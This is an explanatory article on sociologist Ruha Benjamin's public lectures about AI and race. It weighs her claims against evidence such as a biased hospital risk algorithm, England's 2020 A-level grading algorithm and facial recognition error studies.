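# Ruha Benjamin's public lectures, interviews and media commentary on AI and race

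## Who is Ruha Benjamin, and how have her talks on AI and race changed since 2016?

Ruha Benjamin is an American sociologist who studies how science, medicine and technology reflect and reproduce social inequality. She is the Alexander Stewart 1886 Professor of African American Studies at Princeton University and directs the Ida B. Wells Just Data Lab, where students, educators, activists and artists work on how people collect and use data. She founded the lab in 2020, according to the California Faculty Association's *Ruha Benjamin Will Be a 2026 Equity Conference Keynote Speaker* (2026). It is named after the journalist who used statistics to expose lynching in the 1890s. Benjamin received a MacArthur Fellowship in 2024.

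Her talks draw on three of her books. *Race After Technology* (2019) argues that automated systems can deepen racial inequality while looking neutral. *Viral Justice* (2022) is about how small, local changes in the way people live and organise can spread. *Imagination: A Manifesto* (2024) treats imagination as a social force that can serve domination as well as freedom.

Benjamin traces her interest in inequality to her teens. At 15 she moved with her family to the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested atomic weapons. In *American scholar Ruha Benjamin on seeding a new reality with AI*, Ong (2026) reports that she remembers going back and forth between the lawns and golf courses of the American military community on Kwajalein and the crowded poverty of nearby Ebeye. "These aren't parallel universes," she told her Singapore audience. "One requires the other." She reasons about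 technology in much the same way, asking who bears the burden of other people's convenience.

A few terms come up in nearly every talk. An algorithm is a set of step-by-step instructions for turning an input into an output, such as a formula that turns a student's school record into a predicted grade. People write some algorithms by hand. In machine learning, the method behind most current AI, a computer works out the rules from examples, called training data. If the data records past decisions by landlords, police or doctors, the system can learn the patterns in those decisions, including prejudice, without anyone writing a rule about race. Generative AI is machine learning that produces new text, images or sound, as ChatGPT does.

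Benjamin's best-known phrase, the New Jim Code, is her name for technologies that reproduce racial inequality while appearing more objective or progressive than earlier discrimination. It plays on *The New Jim Crow*, the legal scholar Michelle Alexander's book about mass imprisonment, and on the Jim Crow laws, which segregated Black and white Americans, mainly in the South, from the late nineteenth century until the 1960s.

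### Ten years of talks

Benjamin spent 2016–17 on leave at the Institute for Advanced Study, an independent research centre in Princeton. She was looking for her next project and found it in headlines about "racist robots", according to Princeton Info's *Fighting Prejudice, One App at a Time*. In the autumn of 2016 she gave a talk there called "Are Robots Racist?". In *The New Artificial Intelligentsia*, an essay for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Benjamin (2024) recalled that a mathematician in the audience agreed the problems she raised were important, but assured her that AI, as it advanced, would show people how to solve them. The story rests on her own recollection eight years later, but it fits her later lectures, which keep returning to the belief that technology will sort out society by itself.

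The book came out in 2019, and she gave talks about it that year. On 24 September she spoke at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. According to the abstract in the center's *A New Jim Code?* (2019), the talk would cover "biased bots" and "altruistic algorithms". On 30 October she gave a closely related talk in New York, hosted by the institute Data & Society, which published it in full as *Race After Technology*.

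She also gave a version of that lecture in a series run by Microsoft's research arm, with an abstract almost identical to Harvard's. On 15 November 2022 she reused her 2016 title, "Are Robots Racist?", for a lecture on automation in healthcare, according to The Greenwall Foundation's *Ruha Benjamin, PhD, and Meghna Chakrabarti Discuss Technology, Racial Bias, and More* (2022).

Benjamin framed the subject differently in her 2023 TEDWomen talk, *Is Technology Our Savior — or Our Slayer?* She contrasted Silicon Valley's promise that technology will meet every desire with Hollywood's stories of machines that destroy humanity, and offered "ustopia", a future that people make together, as an alternative to both. She built on this at Harvard on 9 and 10 April 2025, when she gave the Tanner Lectures, an endowed series on human values. According to the Mahindra Humanities Center's *The Tanner Lectures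 with Ruha Benjamin* (2025), the first lecture dealt with what she calls the artificial intelligentsia, the technology leaders and investors who present themselves as guides to humanity's future. The second is subtitled "From Artificial Intelligence to Abundant Imagination" on the center's site.

Two months later, in June 2025, she opened the conference of the Italian society for science and technology studies in Milan. The theme was "technology for good". During the conference she spoke with a researcher at the city's Politecnico, and Hesselbein (2025) published the conversation in *Imagining, Critiquing, and Doing*.

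In 2026 "unlearning" became a main theme of Benjamin's talks. Her March keynote to Californian university staff was announced as "Deep Unlearning". On 12 May she spoke at a meeting of civil rights groups in Washington, where she was scheduled for fifteen minutes (agenda: The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, *All Eyes on Tech*, 2026). Hendrix (2026) reports in *The Fight for Civil Rights in the Age of AI* that she asked the audience to unlearn the idea that technology is inevitable.

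She was back in the city on 10 September for the Parker Lecture, a church-sponsored event on ethics in telecommunications, where she went through several things to unlearn, according to the UCC Media Justice Ministry's *Unlearn, imagine, build anew*. On 22 November she gave "Ctrl + Alt + Rethink" to a full house at the Singapore Writers Festival. Western Sydney University's *Public Lecture with Professor Ruha Benjamin* (2026) lists another lecture, "Who Gets to Write the Future?", in Parramatta on 30 November. As of 5 December, no account had appeared to confirm that it took place.

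### What the written record consists of

The written record of these appearances is uneven, and it gets thinner towards the present.

| Appearance | Main written record |
|---|---|
| Institute for Advanced Study, autumn 2016 | Her own recollection, in the 2024 essay |
| Berkman Klein Center, 24 September 2019 | The host's transcript; an audience member's detailed notes |
| Data & Society, 30 October 2019 | Full transcript, with questions |
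| TEDWomen, 2023 | Transcript by a third party |
| Tanner Lectures, 9–10 April 2025 | Abstracts; a short report in Harvard's own news outlet |
| Milan, June 2025 | A long interview in place of the keynote's text |
| Washington, 12 May 2026 | One paragraph on the keynote; full transcript of the discussion after it |
| Parker Lecture, 10 September 2026 | The organiser's recap |
| Singapore, 22 November 2026 | A newspaper report |

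Most of the people who wrote the summaries had invited her or admired the talk. The UCC Media Justice Ministry praised her "trademark oratory skills" and posted a video of the event without her remarks. Ong called the Singapore lecture an "inspirational cri de coeur". Neither account includes a hostile question or anyone in the room disputing a claim.

Some of the apparent move from cases to big ideas between Benjamin's early and late talks may come from the reporting, since a reporter with a few hundred words keeps the memorable lines and drops the worked examples. The change is probably real, because the titles and abstracts, which she or her hosts wrote beforehand, show the same shift. The available record doesn't show how large it is.

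### From cases to assumptions

Benjamin opened both of her 2019 book talks with the same three propositions. First, racism is productive, meaning that it creates things of value for some people while harming others. Second, race and technology shape each other, because social hierarchies exist before any invention and influence which inventions seem necessary. Third, imagination is contested, since many people have to live inside someone else's imagination.

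She then turned straight to Citizen, a phone app that sends users crime alerts drawn from emergency calls and marks the incidents as red dots on a map. The early version, called Vigilante, encouraged users to stop crime, while the later one helped them avoid it. Benjamin was interested in how existing ideas about which neighbourhoods are dangerous, and who looks out of place in them, had made such a tool seem worth building. *A New Jim Code?* (Zong, 2019), a set of notes taken in the Harvard audience, records that she moved on to housing advertisements, first an old newspaper notice that promised white buyers "beneficial restrictions" and then Facebook's menus for choosing who sees an advert. In New York she discussed a healthcare algorithm and, in answer to questions, a soap dispenser that failed to respond to dark skin and a Michigan fraud-detection system that wrongly accused thousands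 of people.

The 2019 Data & Society lecture went beyond critique. Early in the talk, Benjamin said that she would normally work through examples of each kind of New Jim Code, but that for lack of time she would turn to what people were already doing about the problem. She spent most of the remaining lecture on those efforts, describing an app that turned spare change into bail money, protests by Google and Microsoft employees, and a coalition in St Paul, Minnesota, that fought a plan to pool data on young people until the city dropped it.

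The Singapore lecture of 2026 had a different skeleton. Ong lists seven assumptions that Benjamin asked the audience to unlearn:

1. Intelligence is the same thing as smartness.
2. Innovation is the same thing as social progress.
3. Technology propels itself, and human beings do not drive it.
4. Deep learning is only a matter of statistics.
5. Power is only about subjugation.
6. Imagination is superfluous.
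7. Human nature is selfish.

Her other talks explain several of these. The abstract of the opening Tanner lecture criticizes the first, a future in which people treat intelligence as something fixed that can be measured and ranked. She also raised the second at Harvard, where she found it hypocritical to admire plans for Mars colonies as bold while dismissing free public transport as impractical, according to Harvard Gazette's *Future doesn’t have to be dystopian, says Ruha Benjamin* (2025). The third is technological determinism, the belief that technology develops on its own and that society can only adapt. In Singapore she argued that this belief suits the companies, because people who think AI has a will of its own won't question those who run it.

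The fourth is a play on "deep learning", the engineers' term for machine learning with many-layered networks. The Harvard Gazette quoted Benjamin as saying that "computational depth without social and historical depth ain't that deep".

There is less evidence about the last three. The fifth probably relates to the "people power" she praised in Washington, meaning communities' ability to block projects they don't want. The sixth restates her third proposition of 2019, that imagination is a resource people fight over. The seventh resembles the Tanner abstract's discussion of interdependence and solidarity, though neither source sets out her argument that people are less selfish than they suppose.

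Benjamin still used specific cases. In Singapore she discussed Britain's attempt to grade school-leavers by algorithm during the pandemic, and in Washington she recommended the same satirical map of white-collar crime that she had shown in 2019. The abstract for LSE's *Who owns the future?*, held in London in the same month as the Milan keynote, still began with automated decisions in healthcare and policing that deepen discrimination while appearing neutral. But where in 2019 she had started with a product and worked back to the assumptions behind it, by 2026 she started with the assumptions and used a product to illustrate them. She told the Washington audience that the problem went beyond a few bad systems and lay in "a fundamentally corrupt ideology of power and governance". In the discussion afterwards she compared fixing technologies one at a time to playing whack-a-mole.

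This makes her claims harder to check. Researchers can use data to test whether a healthcare algorithm shortchanges Black patients, but it is much less clear what evidence would show that an ideology is corrupt or that human nature isn't selfish.

### "But now what do we do about it?"

Benjamin says her audiences changed before her talks did. When she began *Race After Technology* in 2016, she told Hesselbein, she expected to have to convince people that technology is not neutral. By the time the book appeared in 2019, most of them already agreed and asked, "But now what do we do about it?" She says this pushed her next two books towards alternatives. She attributed the change in mood to Donald Trump's election and Facebook's part in it, the Cambridge Analytica affair (in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook users' data), and the Snowden files. The last of these doesn't fit, since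 Edward Snowden made his disclosures about American surveillance in 2013, before she began the book.

However, evidence from the time also supports the main claim. In October 2019 a listener at Data & Society asked how white audiences reacted to her, and Benjamin answered that she had expected far more pushback than she was getting. She said the challenge now was to channel the mistrust. Her answer is weak evidence about the public, because people who come to a book talk at an institute that studies the harms of technology are likely to be sceptical already. But it is good evidence about why she changed her lectures, since those were the people she was speaking to.

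Her second reason is that around 2018 or 2019 she deliberately turned from academic colleagues towards organisations and social movements, and began writing for them. She told Hesselbein that it surprises her when lecturers assign her work, "because that wasn't my initial audience". According to Zong's notes from 2019, however, when Benjamin was asked who the book was for, she placed it within an existing movement against techno-utopianism but also named her own students, from sociology and Black studies to engineering, among its readers. Many of her hosts have been universities and research institutes, though she has also spoken for TEDWomen, Microsoft, a civil rights coalition, a church ministry and a writers' festival.

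Benjamin now calls herself a "cultural worker". "You all are in the policy world," she told the civil rights advocates in Washington, and she described her own work as dealing with the values and assumptions that create demand for a policy. She made a similar distinction at Harvard in 2019, when someone asked how ethics could get beyond the classroom. She said that she had the easiest job, as a provocateur, and that people inside institutions had the harder job of getting something changed.

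## How does Benjamin say technology discriminates, and does the evidence bear her out?

In New York in October 2019, Benjamin gave her shortest definition of the New Jim Code, a "combination of coded bias and imagined objectivity". The bias enters through the data or the design, and people are less likely to question it because a result on a screen seems objective. In *Black Communities Are Already Living in a Tech Dystopia*, a Truthout interview about the book, she said the decision isn't "coming from a racist judge sitting in front of you".

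Benjamin's idea of discriminatory design covers any system built in a way that treats groups unequally, whether or not anyone means it to. She told the New York audience that she had at first dismissed intention altogether, until a colleague, Tamara Nopper, objected that nobody can design a thing without intending something. She now looks for intentions other than racism, such as the wish to maximise profit, that can harm one group more than another. A claim that a system discriminates in this sense has to be tested against the system's outcomes, because the designer's motives can neither prove nor refute it.

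### Three routes

Data & Society's summary of the lecture lists three ways technology can encode inequality. It can openly amplify racial hierarchies, it can copy social divisions by ignoring them, or it can worsen the bias it was meant to fix. Zong's notes from Harvard record that Benjamin placed these on a spectrum from more obvious to more insidious.

Her example of the open kind is Facebook's advertising menus, which let people selling or renting homes exclude users by race. In *Assessing risk, automating racism*, a 2019 commentary for the journal *Science*, Benjamin cited a 2017 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. It found that Facebook approved within minutes adverts that excluded African Americans, Jews and Spanish speakers, among others, although its own policies forbade this. The evidence is strong, but the case is a poor fit for the name New Jim Code, because a menu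 for excluding African Americans does not look objective.

She often illustrates the second route with predictive policing, software that uses past crime records to suggest where officers should go. She told the interviewer that police in South Central Los Angeles, where she grew up, routinely frisked her classmates at the school gates. She said that in Westwood, the richer area where she later studied, "all kinds of things" happened behind closed doors and never came to light. Software trained on the resulting records would send officers back to South Central, and their new arrests would seem to confirm the prediction. How far this happens depends on which records the software uses, because drug arrests depend heavily on where police look, while burglary reports from victims depend on it much less.

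Benjamin illustrates the third way technology discriminates with Promise, a start-up backed by the rapper Jay-Z. Its supporters presented it as a way to keep people out of jail before trial. Benjamin objected that it tracked them through an app and GPS, which made it easier to lock them up again. She called it dangerous "precisely because it's packaged as social betterment". She cited criticism from the activist group BYP100 but gave no figures on how many of Promise's users went back to jail. Whether she is right also depends on the alternative, because a tracking app is worse than release without conditions, but most people would prefer it to jail.

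### The hospital algorithm

The best-documented case in her lectures is also an example of the second route. American hospitals used a commercial algorithm to pick patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital, along with the data behind the scores and the patients' medical records.

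The software used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and past costs but not race, to predict what each patient's care would cost the following year. It did this well for both Black and white patients. At the median score, care then cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, so anyone who checked only the costs would have called the algorithm fair.

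But the hospital wanted to find the people who most needed help, and it used cost as a proxy for need. American health care spends less on Black patients than on white patients who are just as ill. In this sample, the difference was $1,801 a year for people with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to incur the same costs and get the same score. At the 97th percentile, where patients qualified for the programme automatically, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes and high blood pressure.

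Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated removing this gap by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. The Black share of the automatic group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No working algorithm produced the 46.5% figure. When they trained new algorithms on the hospital's data, the highest-risk group was 14.1% Black if the algorithm predicted total cost and 26.7% if it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions.

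The patients ranked highest by the health-based version accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the cost-based version, so a hospital that mainly wanted to find expensive patients would do worse by switching. The manufacturer nevertheless confirmed the bias in its own records of 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on a trial version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. This version cut the excess illness among Black patients with the same score as white patients by 84%.

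Benjamin told her New York audience that more than twice as many Black patients would have been enrolled if the predictions had matched patients' need. The study's simulation fits her claim, but the retrained algorithm fell a little short of double. Both results concern whom the software would select, and doctors also helped decide who enrolled. When she added that race neutrality is "a deadly force", she went beyond the study, which didn't count deaths. It did estimate, from other research, that differences in blood pressure and diabetes this large are associated with higher mortality.

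In *Science*, Benjamin praised the study but disputed its wording. Black patients do not "cost less", she wrote, "so much as they are valued less". She also rejected the suggestion that the problem was Black patients' lack of trust, and blamed the medical industry's untrustworthiness instead. To connect the algorithm with older discrimination, she imagined it assessing Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman who went to Johns Hopkins Hospital with cancer in 1951. In her scenario, the software underestimates Lacks's needs, the hospital sends her home, and she dies much as she did in reality.

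The hospital data can't show whether "valued less" is the right explanation. Obermeyer and colleagues list several possible causes of the spending gap, including poverty, discrimination by doctors and mistrust. They also cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors and found that those who saw Black doctors took up more preventive care. This suggests that interactions between doctors and patients affect care, but it doesn't show how much of the $1,801 gap they explain. Benjamin would trace much of the poverty to racism too, which is a broader historical claim.

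Her Harvard remark about computational and social depth applies well here. A more powerful model with the same target would have predicted costs more accurately and still missed sick Black patients. Avoiding that error required someone to know that the relationship between spending and illness differs by race.

Benjamin and the researchers differ over how much the repair achieves. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that biases of this kind are fixable. Benjamin told Data & Society's audience that fixing the algorithm was "perfectly fine" but would leave the insurance system and racism in medical training unchanged. She called this a "both/and" position.

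She also doubts that evidence of inequality leads to reform by itself. She described to Truthout's readers research by colleagues at Stanford, who showed white Americans figures on racial disparities in imprisonment. People who saw starker figures were less willing to support changing the laws behind the disparities. The hospital study had a better result, perhaps because a manufacturer can change a prediction target without first persuading the public.

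### The A-level algorithm

The British grading algorithm that Benjamin discussed in Singapore replaced the 2020 A-levels, the exams that largely decide university places. Ong paraphrases her as saying that students from working-class and more diverse schools got lower grades than their wealthier, whiter counterparts. In a direct quotation, Benjamin said that the system was "reflecting and reproducing existing forms of inequity". Official figures for England support the quotation better than the paraphrase.

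Teachers first estimated a grade for every student and ranked the students in each subject. The algorithm then adjusted the grades to fit the school's past results and its current students' earlier attainment. Most of the adjustments that mattered lowered grades, because teachers had been generous. After a public outcry, the exam regulator, Ofqual, let students keep the higher of the teacher's and the algorithm's grades.

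Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) compares the teachers' grades with the algorithm's for three roughly equal groups of students, divided by how poor their neighbourhoods were. *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level* (Lee, Stringer and Zanini, 2020) gives the same comparison by ethnicity. The table shows the percentage of entries that reached each grade.

| Group | A or above: 2019 exams | A or above: teachers, 2020 | A or above: algorithm, 2020 | C or above: 2019 exams | C or above: teachers, 2020 | C or above: algorithm, 2020 |
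|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest third | 20.0 | 31.4 | 21.0 | 72.6 | 85.0 | 74.6 |
| Richest third | 27.6 | 39.7 | 28.3 | 80.3 | 89.3 | 81.0 |
| Black students | 16.4 | 27.1 | 17.7 | 70.2 | 83.2 | 71.3 |
| White students | 24.7 | 36.7 | 25.5 | 77.8 | 88.1 | 79.1 |

Poorer students got lower grades, as they had in the 2019 exams. Whether the algorithm marked them down more depends on the grade. The share of grades at C or above fell by 10.4 percentage points for the poorest third of students and 8.3 points for the richest third. At A and above, the richest third lost more, 11.4 points compared with 10.4. But the poorest third had fewer of these top grades, so their loss was proportionally larger, at about a third compared with 29%.

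The pattern by race is similar. Black students lost more points than white students at C and above (12 against 9), but fewer at A and above. "Whiter" is also too simple a description of who did well, because students of Chinese background got the highest grades of any ethnic group under the algorithm, as they had in 2019.

Lee and colleagues found no evidence that the algorithm's grades were systematically biased against poorer or ethnic minority students. They wrote for Ofqual, which was judging its own method, but their benchmark is the larger problem. They tested whether the gaps between groups had grown since 2018 and 2019, and an algorithm designed to keep results close to those of earlier years would be expected to pass. The finding is therefore evidence against the charge that the algorithm created new inequality, but it is consistent with Benjamin's point that the algorithm reproduced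 existing inequality.

Teachers' grades would have narrowed the class gap at C and above from 7.7 percentage points in 2019 to 4.3, while the algorithm's grades narrowed it only to 6.4. The algorithm therefore cut disadvantaged students' grades more than other students', but part of that difference may have been a correction, because Ofqual notes research showing that teachers overestimate disadvantaged students' grades more.

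The official figures are incomplete because data on class and ethnicity are missing for 44% of private school entries. Carr (2020) reported in *A-level results 2020* that, under the algorithm, the share of top grades rose by 4.7 points at private schools, 2 points at comprehensives and only 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. This difference is the best evidence for the version of Benjamin's claim that Ong reports. However, private schools still had the larger increase after the algorithm was dropped. According to Schools Week's *Private schools got biggest top A-levels boost after grade U-turn* (2020), their share of top grades was then up 16.6 points on the previous year, compared with 12.7 points at state schools.

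### Facial recognition

Benjamin makes two claims against facial recognition. The first is that the software makes more mistakes with darker faces, and that police who rely on it may arrest the wrong person. Better engineering could fix those mistakes, but it would not answer her second claim, that software without them can still serve unjust policing.

In New York she moved from the faulty soap dispenser to the work of the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, and asked what such failures would mean once police adopted the technology. Buolamwini's best-known study, published with Timnit Gebru in 2018, tested commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph, and found that they were wrong much more often for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Guessing a person's sex is a different task from finding a suspect in a database.

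In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, ran a closer test. It examined 189 algorithms and found that many wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times more often when the faces were Black or Asian than when they were white. Some of the most accurate algorithms showed much smaller differences. Those ratios are too old to be taken as the error rate of any system in use today. Because products differ so much, NIST has continued to test newer ones and publish results by demographic group.

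Even a very low error rate can produce false leads when the database is large. If a system wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, a search through ten million photographs will turn up about ten innocent people.

Detroit police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in January 2020 after software matched his driving-licence photograph to a shoplifter on a store's security video. People made mistakes too, including a security contractor who picked Williams out of a set of photographs although she had seen the theft only on video. In 2024 the city settled his lawsuit and agreed that officers would no longer make arrests based on a match alone. His case bears out Benjamin's first claim, but single cases can't show how often such arrests occur or how much the software is to blame.

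Police have a reasonable argument for keeping the technology. After a robbery with no witnesses, a camera image may be the only lead. Eyewitness memory, the traditional alternative, is unreliable too. If officers treat a match as a tip and look for independent evidence, they can catch many of the software's errors before anyone goes to jail.

Benjamin replies that this debate starts too late. At the Washington meeting in May 2026, Hendrix asked whether civil rights groups could keep up with the government's new AI tools, including Mobile Fortify, a face-scanning app for immigration agents. Benjamin answered with her whack-a-mole comparison and called for protections before such tools are released, as with new drugs.

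She similarly argued that a data centre running on clean energy could still support surveillance. By the same reasoning, police could still point a facial recognition system mostly at Black neighbourhoods or at protesters, even if it worked equally well on everyone. Accuracy tests can't establish or refute this, since it concerns how people use the system. Establishing it would take records of whom police search for and what happens to those people afterwards.

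In 2019 Benjamin described bans and moratoriums on facial recognition as "just a starting point" and called for a new way of governing technology. She didn't say whether any police use, such as a search for a kidnapped child, would be acceptable under strict rules.

### Reviewers and the human alternative

The Nation's *The Ghost in the Machine*, a largely admiring review of *Race After Technology*, complained that the book's many secondary sources can make it feel "more like a literature review than a focused thesis". Benjamin's lectures also draw on other people's research, taking the Facebook case from ProPublica and the hospital case from Obermeyer and colleagues. She acknowledged to her New York audience that some readers found the book "all over the place", but said she wanted to connect technologies that people usually keep apart. That is a legitimate aim for a synthesis, but each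 example is only as strong as the research behind it, and there is far more research behind the hospital algorithm example than the Promise one.

*Apps in Black and White*, a 2021 review in the *European Journal of Sociology*, cites the legal scholar Lior Strahilevitz's article "Privacy versus Antidiscrimination." Strahilevitz argues that employers or landlords who can't see an applicant's actual record may use race as a rough guide instead. If he is right, collecting less data about people could sometimes increase discrimination, and Benjamin's suspicion of data-gathering would need exceptions.

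The most practical objection is that an algorithm can be biased and still be fairer than the people it replaces. Science Friday's *Artificial Intelligence Is a Growing Part of the Criminal Justice System* set Benjamin's warnings about courtroom risk scores beside the work of Sharad Goel, a Stanford engineering professor who was developing such a tool. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, an ally who runs the civil rights centre that hosted the Washington meeting, raised the same objection there. She said that some AI tools for valuing homes in Black communities were "less biased" than the existing appraisal system, but named no study. Benjamin didn't dispute the point and turned to tools that communities could own.

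The hospital study offers firmer support. Doctors there could use their own judgement about many of the patients the algorithm flagged, and 19.2% of those who enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%. So the doctors corrected little of the bias, and an algorithm with a better target would have corrected much more. The doctors were working from the biased scores, though, so this isn't a fair comparison between people and machines.

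Benjamin had an answer to this objection in her *Science* commentary, where she wrote that automated systems draw their data from past human decisions and can then discriminate on a much larger scale than any individual. Home valuation software, for example, might predict sale prices more evenly than a human appraiser does, yet pass on the low prices that segregation left in Black neighbourhoods. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to compare its valuations with something other than past sales, as Obermeyer and colleagues had to look beyond costs to the patients' health.

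## What does she say about generative AI and the people who build it?

The hospital and A-level algorithms each did one job, and researchers could check the results, but companies sell generative AI as something far broader. In her lectures since 2023, Benjamin has talked less about the errors of particular products and more about the stories people tell about where AI is heading, and about who gains from those stories.

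### Rescue and ruin

In her 2023 TED talk, Benjamin said the public hears two stories about the future. In Silicon Valley's story, technology is a saviour. Chatbots and driverless cars instantly meet every want, and people eventually merge with their machines and become "superhuman". In Hollywood's story, technology is a slayer that displaces and dominates humanity.

Benjamin argued that the two stories share a premise despite their different endings. In both, technology is "in the driver's seat" and people only feel its effects, a view called technological determinism. Both therefore leave out what she calls the "human inputs", the values and interests of the people who decide what to build. If nobody seems to have made these decisions, the people who did are not questioned or overruled, and they keep their power.

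In Singapore, she argued that this belief suits the companies, and she also showed the audience the people who benefit. Ong reports that she got a laugh with a gallery of technology bosses, including Tim Cook, Elon Musk and Sundar Pichai, labelled "broligarchy".

The argument works better against Silicon Valley than against Hollywood. Of the three films she named at TED, only *The Matrix* is about machines that rule people. In *Blade Runner* a corporation manufactures the artificial humans, and in *The Hunger Games* a rich capital makes children from poorer districts fight to the death. Viewers of either film can easily see that people are in charge. *The Terminator*, which she mentioned in Singapore, fits her point better.

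According to The Student Life's *From artificial intelligence to collective wisdom*, Bradley Gommiah, a student at Harvey Mudd College in California, asked Benjamin whether the real contrast was between technology and people, or between rich people and "the rest of us". She answered that "the elite know the harm they've created", then discussed cooperative ownership. Gommiah had a point, because people can steer technology without the public doing so. At the University of Rhode Island in February 2024, Benjamin complained that the "humans behind the screen", who by her own account are a small group, were missing from both scripts.

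Her most useful example of their power is Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google that planned a high-tech district on Toronto's waterfront. In the interview *Imagining 2025 and Beyond with Dr. Ruha Benjamin* (Hendrix, 2024), she said the company had consulted Indigenous residents and then published a report that ignored their recommendations. She called such exercises "democratic theater". Sidewalk Labs abandoned the plan in 2020 after years of local opposition, though it blamed economic uncertainty during the pandemic.

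### The artificial intelligentsia and the charge of eugenics

Benjamin calls the people behind AI the "artificial intelligentsia". The Mahindra Humanities Center lists her first Tanner lecture as "Who Owns the Future? The Artificial Intelligentsia & the New Eugenics". In that lecture she described them as "self-appointed stewards of our collective future" who sell technical solutions to problems they help create, according to quotations in *‘We can call bullshit on their eugenic futures’*, a post in The Nerd Reich, a newsletter hostile to Silicon Valley's billionaires. At the Parker Lecture in 2026 she warned that these leaders want people to see democracy as outdated software, the UCC Media Justice Ministry reports.

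Eugenics was a movement, strongest in the early twentieth century, to improve the human population by controlling who had children. Its supporters brought about forced sterilisation in the United States and elsewhere, and the Nazis used its ideas to justify mass murder. Benjamin uses the word more broadly, so it can apply to the thinking of people who hold no view about genes or breeding. She told Hendrix in 2024 that a eugenic imagination ranks groups and "considers some people more disposable than others".

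In her 2024 essay for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Benjamin turned from the harm AI does to what she called its "insidious inputs", the values of its creators. She argued that the future they imagine is meant for a sliver of humanity, while everyone else struggles on an overheating planet.

Much of her evidence concerns what rich technologists spend their money on. At Harvard she pointed to billionaires who build bunkers, hope to cheat death by having their bodies frozen, and scout for "network states", online communities that aim to acquire land and govern themselves. Such people "are not reliable stewards of the collective good", she said, as quoted in the Harvard Gazette. She also said that leaving social decisions to algorithms hurts the same groups that the eugenics movement harmed. In the essay she also cited Lavender and the Gospel, systems that Israel's military has used to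 select targets in Gaza, and asked why anyone would give deadly inventions such sweet names.

This evidence isn't enough to support her charge. A bunker shows that its owner fears a disaster and intends to survive it. That may be selfish, but it doesn't imply that other people deserve to die. Israeli military intelligence developed the targeting systems, so the systems' names are poor evidence of what Californian executives believe. And as the hospital case showed, an algorithm can harm the groups that eugenicists harmed even if its designers have very different ideas.

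Some statements by the people concerned offer better evidence. An opinion article in Daily Maverick (2024) quotes Musk as saying that it is "probably bad" if each generation of "smart people" has fewer children, which is close to a classic eugenic worry. It also mentions William Shockley, a founding figure of Silicon Valley who spent his later years campaigning for racist eugenics. Scientific American's *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’* argues that such beliefs are returning under the name "human biodiversity".

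The people Benjamin accuses can reply that she has mistaken a few men's opinions for the outlook of an industry. Musk has said that he doesn't want anyone else to stop having children. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay in 2024 about a future in which AI helps cure most diseases and brings rapid growth to poor countries. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped fund a study that gave low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. These leaders' taste in fiction doesn't fit the charge neatly either. In their critical study *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, Boucher and McAvan (2026) note that Musk, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos all profess to love Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, a society of plenty for everyone.

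A similar dispute surrounds "TESCREAL", an acronym used by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres for a group of movements interested in the far future and in enhancing humans. They trace the group to eugenics, and Torres has credited Benjamin as an influence. The group includes effective altruism, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply from a writer sympathetic to the accused, grants that the label identifies real philosophical roots of conversations in Silicon Valley. But effective altruists have given large sums to prevent malaria in Africa, which is hard to reconcile with treating the world's poor as expendable.

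Benjamin could answer that generosity isn't the issue. She told Hendrix in 2024 that she wanted to replace a "charity model", in which the fortunate help the unfortunate, with one where people see their well-being as bound together. A billionaire who gives money away still decides who gets it. This is a reasonable objection to concentrated power, and it doesn't depend on any claim about eugenics. The charge of eugenics is about what people value, so she would have to support it person by person. There is some support for it in Musk's case, but what she has offered in public isn't enough to support it for the artificial intelligentsia as a whole.

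### Books, classrooms and choice

Benjamin's fullest remarks on generative AI itself come from the conversation in Milan. Hesselbein wondered whether writing prompts for a chatbot might be creative, since students have to think about how to ask a question. Benjamin agreed that it might. But she said that if the answers depend on "the theft of the work of writers", whose copyrighted books went into the training data, and on artists' work, any assessment of the tool has to take that into account.

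Whether it is legally theft depends on how a company got the books. Later in June 2025, a federal judge in California ruled in a lawsuit authors had brought against Anthropic. He found that training a model on lawfully purchased books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that the company had no right to build a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. Benjamin's word therefore suits the pirated copies better than the purchased ones. Her objection isn't purely legal, though, and a novelist may feel robbed when a company trains a model on her book, even if it bought a copy.

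Her other complaint was about consent. She told Hesselbein that generative AI had thrown education into a "free-for-all", and that people who might have spent their whole lives not caring about AI now had to deal with it. She had heard of some who retired because they couldn't or didn't want to. Benjamin's point is that people can't opt out of generative AI the way they can decline to buy a product, because other people's use of it changes their jobs. For example, a teacher who never opens ChatGPT still has to decide what a take-home essay proves.

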